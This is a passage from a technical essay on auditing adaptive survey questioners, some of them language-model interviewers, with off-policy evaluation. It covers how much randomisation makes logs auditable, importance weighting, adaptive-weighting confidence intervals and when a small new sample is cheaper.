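An imperfect simulator can still be useful. In the deterministic running example, the questioner raised support if fewer than 70% of the people who said yes would have supported the proposal in wording G. If a simulator predicts 50%, the accusation of steering is correct unless that prediction is at least 20 points too low.

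However, the auditor can't use the log to show that the error is smaller than that, and a doubly robust estimate wouldn't correct it. The auditor has to rely on how well the simulator did in other experiments and argue that this case is similar.

### An audit cannot assume what it is testing

A method that assumes there are no route effects will always estimate them as zero, so an auditor can't use it to look for them. Replaying the 1950 poll would lead the auditor to wrongly clear the pollster, and a larger log would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

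The adaptive test's model assumes that a student's chance of success on each question is fixed, whatever came before. A more flexible response model can make the same assumption less obviously. For example, a simulator given only a summary of the person's opinions, without the questions that led to them, can't reproduce any effect those questions had beyond the summary.

An auditor can sometimes make this assumption without circularity. For example, an auditor may suspect that a questioner hid tenants' worries about rent by rarely asking tenants about it. The suspicion is about who was asked, so assuming that the rent question has no effect on other answers doesn't presuppose whether the suspicion is right.

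An auditor can also make the assumption for some questions and not others. In the survey with ten optional questions, suppose the auditor worries that two of the first nine affect answers to the tenth, but not the other seven. To evaluate a policy that asks only the tenth question, the auditor would keep the interviews that asked it and neither of the two suspect questions. About 125 of the 1,000 interviews qualify, compared with one under exact matching and 500 under the full assumption. The best candidates for the assumption are questions about facts, such as age or household size.

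### Which parts can the log check?

If the questioner sometimes skipped a question at random, the auditor can compare later answers from people who got it and people who didn't. The people compared must have the same history up to that point, or be weighted to make them comparable. A clear difference shows that the question had an effect. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it had none. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so an effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

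A second check is to estimate the same result with and without the assumption. If the log has enough support, exact matching and semi-offline weighting should agree apart from chance. Caniglia and colleagues made this comparison for HIV care, and the estimated differences in five-year survival were within about one percentage point of each other. But some of the 95% intervals without the assumption were several points wide, so the agreement doesn't rule out small direct effects.

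They also note that the assumption could fail if a visit for a blood test leads to cancer screening or other care that the database doesn't record. In an interview, it could fail in the same way if a question does anything besides collect an answer, such as remind people of an event, suggest what a normal answer would be or make them want to appear consistent. An auditor can read the questions for possible effects like these even if the log is too small for a statistical test.

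Neither statistical check is possible when everyone with the same history got the follow-up, because the log contains nobody comparable who didn't get it.

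## How much randomisation makes a questioner auditable?

A developer can make a deterministic questioner auditable by having it occasionally depart from its usual choice at random. Suppose the developer changes the rule in the deterministic running example so that people who say yes to question 1 get wording G with probability *e* and F otherwise, while people who say no still always get G. Any *e* above zero gives the log support for "always G", but if *e* is very small, the estimate is too imprecise to use.

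Each interview contributes *w* × *Y* to the plain estimate, where *Y* is 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else. Half of all respondents say yes, a share *e* of them get G, and half of those support the proposal. Each of these supporters contributes 1/*e*. The people who say no have a weight of 1, and 30% of them support the proposal. The average squared contribution is therefore

0.5 × *e* × 0.5 × (1/*e*)² + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25/*e* + 0.15

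Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.4² = 0.16, gives the variance for one interview:

variance = 0.25/*e* − 0.01

The standard error is the square root of this variance divided by the number of interviews:

| Probability of G after a yes | Standard error with 1,000 interviews | Interviews for a standard error of 2 points | New "always G" interviews that would be as informative as 1,000 logged ones |
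|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 points | 62,500 | 10 |
| 5% | 7.1 points | 12,500 | 48 |
| 20% | 3.5 points | 3,100 | 194 |
| 50% | 2.2 points | 1,200 | 490 |
| 100% | 1.5 points | 600 | 1,000 |

A standard error of 2 points takes about 300 people who say yes and then get wording G, whatever the probability of assigning G. If that probability is lower, the survey needs more interviews to reach 300. At 5% it needs 12,500, and even a perfect response model would only cut that to about 6,500.

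For a single choice, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* gives a probability above which asking a question is sure to lower the mean squared error, compared with never asking it. With 1,000 interviews in this example, that probability is 0.4%. An audit needs a much higher probability, because at 0.4% only about two people would say yes and get G, and the standard error would be 25 points, as large as the bias from never using G.

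To test an accusation of steering, the auditor also needs enough people who were asked wording F. The original questioner would record 50% support, and the "always G" policy would record 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 4,200 interviews if *e* is 5%, 1,300 if it is 20% and 930 if it is 50%. Raising *e* much above 50% increases the number of interviews needed again, because too few people get F.

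### What the randomness costs

*Double Clipping* (2023) explains that too much randomisation makes a recommendation system worse for its users, while too little produces occasional huge weights. In an interview, the harm from randomising depends on the alternative question. Using wording G for some of the people who say yes does almost no harm if both wordings are equally clear. But an interviewer that replaces its most informative question with a random one learns less about the person, and one that asks a homeowner about rent looks careless.

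Even an unsuitable question can be worth asking occasionally. In the 1990 survey of older men discussed by Manski and Molinari, only 192 men were asked about bathing, so the share of all the men who would have reported help could have been anywhere from 7.3% to 98%. Asking a random 5% of the other 1,900 men would have added 95 short questions to the whole survey. If all 95 had said no, the upper end of the range would have fallen to about 10%, with 95% confidence.

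Designers of health apps face a similar trade-off. Their apps learn when to send each person a prompt, such as a reminder to stand up, and researchers later want to know whether the prompts work. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) keeps the app's preferred probability *p* within limits that the scientific team chooses:

probability used = min(*p*ₘₐₓ, max(*p*, *p*ₘᵢₙ))

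*Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) proves that suitable limits on the randomisation probabilities guarantee a chosen chance of detecting the prompts' effect. The guarantee weakens if the researchers overestimate the effect or use the wrong model of it. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) applies such limits to prompts that lose their effect when people get them too often and regain it after a break. In tests on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the method kept a high chance of detecting effects without making the personalised choices much worse.

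### Four designs for a longer interview

A minimum probability at every choice becomes less useful for evaluation as interviews get longer, because the weights multiply. Suppose an interview has ten choices between two questions, and the questioner asks the lower-ranked one 5% of the time. A target policy that departs from the usual questions at one point matches about 32 in every 1,000 interviews. With two departures it matches fewer than two in 1,000, and with three, about one in 11,500. The same randomisation gives 40% of respondents at least one question that the questioner would not normally have asked.

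The developer can avoid most of this loss by randomising less often. Suppose the auditor wants to evaluate a fixed questionnaire that departs from the usual questions at three of the ten points. The table compares four designs, using a minimum of 10% for the first:

| Design | Interviews per 1,000 that match the fixed questionnaire throughout | Interviews per 1,000 with at least one unusual question |
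|---|---|---|
| 10% minimum at every choice | 0.5 | 651 |
| Coin flip at each of the three disputed points | 125 | 875 |
| Random tenth of respondents get the fixed questionnaire | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed block of questions added to every interview | 0 | None, but every interview is longer |

Setting a minimum probability for each option at every choice is the most flexible design. It gives some support to every route, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and can show the effect of a single change reasonably well. But it is a poor way to evaluate a policy that makes several changes.

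Coin flips at the disputed points let the auditor study each disputed habit separately, with about half of the interviews on each side, but someone has to identify those points before the survey starts. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) derives an error bound which suggests that more data is most useful at points that the target policy reaches often and where the final result depends heavily on what happens next. In an interview, a follow-up that decides whether the system classifies someone as a firm supporter matters more than one that asks for an example.

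Assigning a random group to a fixed questionnaire takes only one random choice per interview, so the weights don't grow with interview length. Giving the questionnaire to 10% of 1,000 people yields 100 matching interviews, whether it has ten questions or fifty. The other 90% aren't exposed to any unsuitable questions it contains. However, the group's answers can be used to evaluate only that questionnaire and shorter versions that stop partway through.

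The groups should also differ only in the feature the auditor wants to test. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment by Deng and colleagues that gave one group adaptive AI interviews and another static questionnaires. Simulations of the participants, built from their answers, predicted marketing ratings equally accurately in both groups. But the static questionnaire had no follow-ups, so the comparison mixes the effect of adapting the questions with the effect of asking more of them.

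Su and colleagues included a fixed block of follow-ups in their own study. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten core questions and three to five adaptive follow-ups. The 26 people in the second of two waves also answered four follow-ups that were the same for everyone. A second language model used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to 25 dilemmas. For those 26 people, it got 40.2% right with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones (95% interval for the difference, −2.8 to 4.2 points).

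This is weak evidence that adaptive and fixed questions are interchangeable. A model given no information about the people got 39.2% right across the whole sample, so perhaps neither kind of follow-up contained much that was useful for these predictions. The adaptive follow-ups did raise the share of people whose self-reported personality type the model could identify, from 33% with the core questions alone to 54%. The fixed block was also shorter and came last, after the dilemmas, so its answers could reflect everything before it.

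A fixed block of questions removes selection effects because everyone answers the same questions. If the block comes at the end, answers to it may still depend on which questions each respondent saw in the adaptive part. Putting it at the start avoids these route effects, but the block may then influence the adaptive part. A developer could put the block first for a random half of respondents and last for the others, then compare the two groups' answers to measure how much the rest of the interview changes them.

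### Choosing the probabilities

The best logging probabilities depend on what the developer knows before the survey starts. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives them for the plain estimator and a single choice. If the developer knows the target policy but not how people will answer, the safest logging policy is the target policy itself. If the target is deterministic, it is the best logging policy even when the answers are predictable, so the standard error in the first table is lowest when *e* is 100%.

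If the target policy chooses at random and the developer can predict the answers, a different logging policy does better than the target:

π₀(*q* | *h*) is proportional to π(*q* | *h*) × √*m*(*h*, *q*)

Here *m*(*h*, *q*) is the share of people with that history who would say yes to the question. Suppose 90% would say yes to question A and 10% to question B, and the target policy asks A 10% of the time and B 90%. The best logging policy asks A 25% of the time. A no counts as zero however large its weight, so yes answers cause most of the plain estimator's random error. The best logging policy therefore gives smaller weights to the question more likely to get a yes.

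This rule suits clicks and purchases better than opinions. If the auditor codes no as 1 and yes as 0, the best probability for A falls from 25% to about 4%, even though the interview is the same. With a perfect response model in a doubly robust estimator, the best probability is the target policy's 10% under either coding. A developer who isn't sure which estimator the auditor will use therefore has good reason to stay close to the target policy.

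An auditor may also have several target policies in mind. The rule then replaces π(*q* | *h*) with its root mean square over the possible targets. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the auditor will evaluate "always G" and a 20% chance that the auditor will evaluate "always F". If support is similar under both wordings, the developer should use G about two-thirds of the time, rather than 80%, to avoid evaluating the less likely target too poorly.

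If the developer knows neither the target nor the answers, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case, but it can do very badly in ordinary cases. In one simulation, a system had 10,000 items to recommend, and the target policy picked at random from the ten most appealing. Only one in every 1,000 records in a uniform log includes one of those ten, and that record gets a weight of 1,000. Another policy logged picks from the ten items with the highest predicted appeal, and 1,000 of its records were as useful as 100,000 uniform ones, even though the predictions were imperfect.

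Most questions in a large bank make no sense after a given answer, so choosing uniformly among them would waste interviews. Randomising over a short list of sensible questions wastes far fewer, but the list must include the neutral alternatives that an auditor might want to test. If the developer includes only questions that the questioner already tends to ask, the log will have no support for evaluating those alternatives.

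These results cover one choice per person. For several choices in a row, *ReVar* (2022) derives the best way to collect data for a known target policy when the possible sequences form a tree, as they do in a branching interview. The method relies on estimates of how variable the later results are at each branch, and it evaluated the target with lower error than running the target itself. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) also aims to evaluate a target more precisely by running a different policy. Neither approach helps much when an auditor's target is a deterministic questionnaire, because the plain estimator can't use any interview that departs from it.

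### Questioners that learn between respondents

Some questioners change the probability of asking each question as answers come in. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (Velez, 2024) describes a survey of 820 people in which each person named an issue that mattered to them. A language model turned new issues into questions for later respondents, who rated how important each issue was. An algorithm called Thompson sampling chose eight issues for each person, favouring those with high ratings, and updated its probabilities after every respondent. Each issue kept a probability of at least 1%. Such a minimum works only with a limited number of questions, because the minimums for 100 questions would use up all the probability and the algorithm could not favour any of them.

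Simple averages are biased when a questioner learns from earlier answers. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a two-stage trial, adapted here to a survey. Two wordings have the same true support, 50%. The first 200 people get one or the other by coin flip, and each of the next 200 has a 90% chance of getting whichever wording is ahead. If one wording happens to get 55 supporters among its first 100 people, it goes to about 180 more and ends with an average near 51.8%. If it gets only 45, it goes to about 20 more and ends near 45.8%. These outcomes are equally likely, but their average is 48.8%, because bad luck at the start reduces the number of later answers that could correct it.

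Importance weighting removes this bias, and the two estimates become 52.5% and 47.5%. However, the second half of the survey adds a random error of about 2 points if the wording is ahead and nearly 8 if it is behind. Over many surveys, the estimates are a mixture of precise and imprecise ones, which doesn't follow a bell curve. Ordinary confidence intervals can therefore be wrong even in a very large survey where no probability falls below 10%.

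Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, address this problem by giving less weight to the periods that are least informative about the target policy. They start from the doubly robust estimate for each person and measure its likely variance by

*v* = average over histories of Σ π(*q* | *h*)² / π₀(*q* | *h*)

where the sum covers every possible question. One version of the method weights each estimate by 1/√*v*, which keeps the variance stable over time. Another uses 1/*v*, which makes the variance of the final average as small as possible.

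Suppose the questioner in the running example uses G after a yes 50% of the time for 500 interviews, then 5% of the time for another 500. For "always G", *v* rises from 1.5 to 10.5. With a perfect response model, the standard errors are:

| How the auditor combines the interviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for all 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| First 500 only | 2.7 points |
| Weights of 1/√*v* | 2.8 points |
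| Weights of 1/*v* | 2.5 points |

If the auditor weights all interviews equally, including the later ones makes the estimate worse than discarding them. Zhan and colleagues tested adaptive weighting on 86 public datasets and found that it reduced the error on most of them and halved it on many.

A version with larger error can be better for an audit if its confidence intervals are more reliable. The proof that the intervals are valid covers weights of 1/√*v* but not 1/*v*. Calculating *v* separately for each history reduces the error further, but in a simulation where every option had the same effect, the resulting intervals missed the true value too often. In an audit, this would be the case where the questioner's choices made no difference, so such intervals could support a false accusation.

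The probabilities also must not fall too fast. Zhan and colleagues require the probability for respondent number *t* to stay above a constant times 1/*t*^α, with α below one-half. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) offers another way to calculate intervals, with a similar limit. If a question's probability falls as 1/√*t*, about 200 of the first 10,000 people will get it, compared with only about 27 if it falls as 1/*t*^0.8.

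*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) allows any α below 1 but estimates a different quantity, which is how much better the best policy in a given class would do than a baseline. The method works even when several policies tie for best. An auditor could use it to estimate the most that any rule for choosing between F and G could raise support, compared with a neutral script.

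All of these interval methods assume each person gets one choice. For sequences of choices, Madhow and colleagues prove that a questioner that explores enough on average can still produce a useless log. Suppose a developer tosses one coin before the survey begins. If it lands heads, the questioner tries both wordings throughout, and if it lands tails, it never uses G after a yes. The questioner explores enough on average, but half of its possible logs would lack support for "always G". The auditor therefore needs to count how often each question actually came up after each kind of history.

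An auditor who checks the results every week and stops when they look convincing needs intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Hadad and colleagues discuss such intervals, called confidence sequences. They are often wider than ordinary confidence intervals, but they work for simple averages even if the questioner chooses deterministically, provided it asks the question.

### When a small new sample is cheaper

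Reweighting an existing log costs almost nothing, so the auditor should first check whether the result is precise enough. If it isn't, a small number of new interviews may help more than a large amount of old data. In the running example, 48 new interviews with "always G" are as informative as 1,000 logged ones in which people who said yes got G 5% of the time. Continuing to collect the log is cheaper only if each new interview costs more than about 20 extra logged ones, which is unlikely when both use the same software and recruit people in the same way.

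The auditor can also combine old and new interviews. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, treat them as one log from an average policy. If a share α of the combined log is new, the weight for a single choice is

*w* = π(*q* | *h*) / [(1 − α) π₀(*q* | *h*) + α π₁(*q* | *h*)]

where π₁ is the policy used for the new interviews. The estimate is unbiased even if the old log lacks support, as long as the new interviews fill the gap. Tucker and Joachims also show how to choose π₁ so that it concentrates on whatever the old log lacks.

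Suppose the auditor has a log of 1,000 interviews from the deterministic questioner and wants a standard error of 2 points for "always G". Without the log, this takes 600 new interviews. With it, about 400 are enough if the auditor estimates support separately for people who said yes and people who said no, because the log already shows how people who said no respond to G.

Combining the samples is valid only if opinion has stayed the same since the old interviews. Without that assumption, the 600 new interviews can still show what "always G" would record today, but not what it would have recorded last March if opinion has changed. To investigate a past survey, the auditor needs random choices that the developer built in at the time.

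Reweighting also becomes more attractive as the number of target policies grows. Testing 20 questionnaires separately, with 600 new interviews each, would take 12,000 interviews. A log with coin flips at four well-chosen points supports 16 combinations of choices, and each combination matches about one interview in 16. With 9,600 interviews, every combination would have about 600. That is the same total as 16 separate samples, but the auditor could also use half of the log to study each choice on its own.
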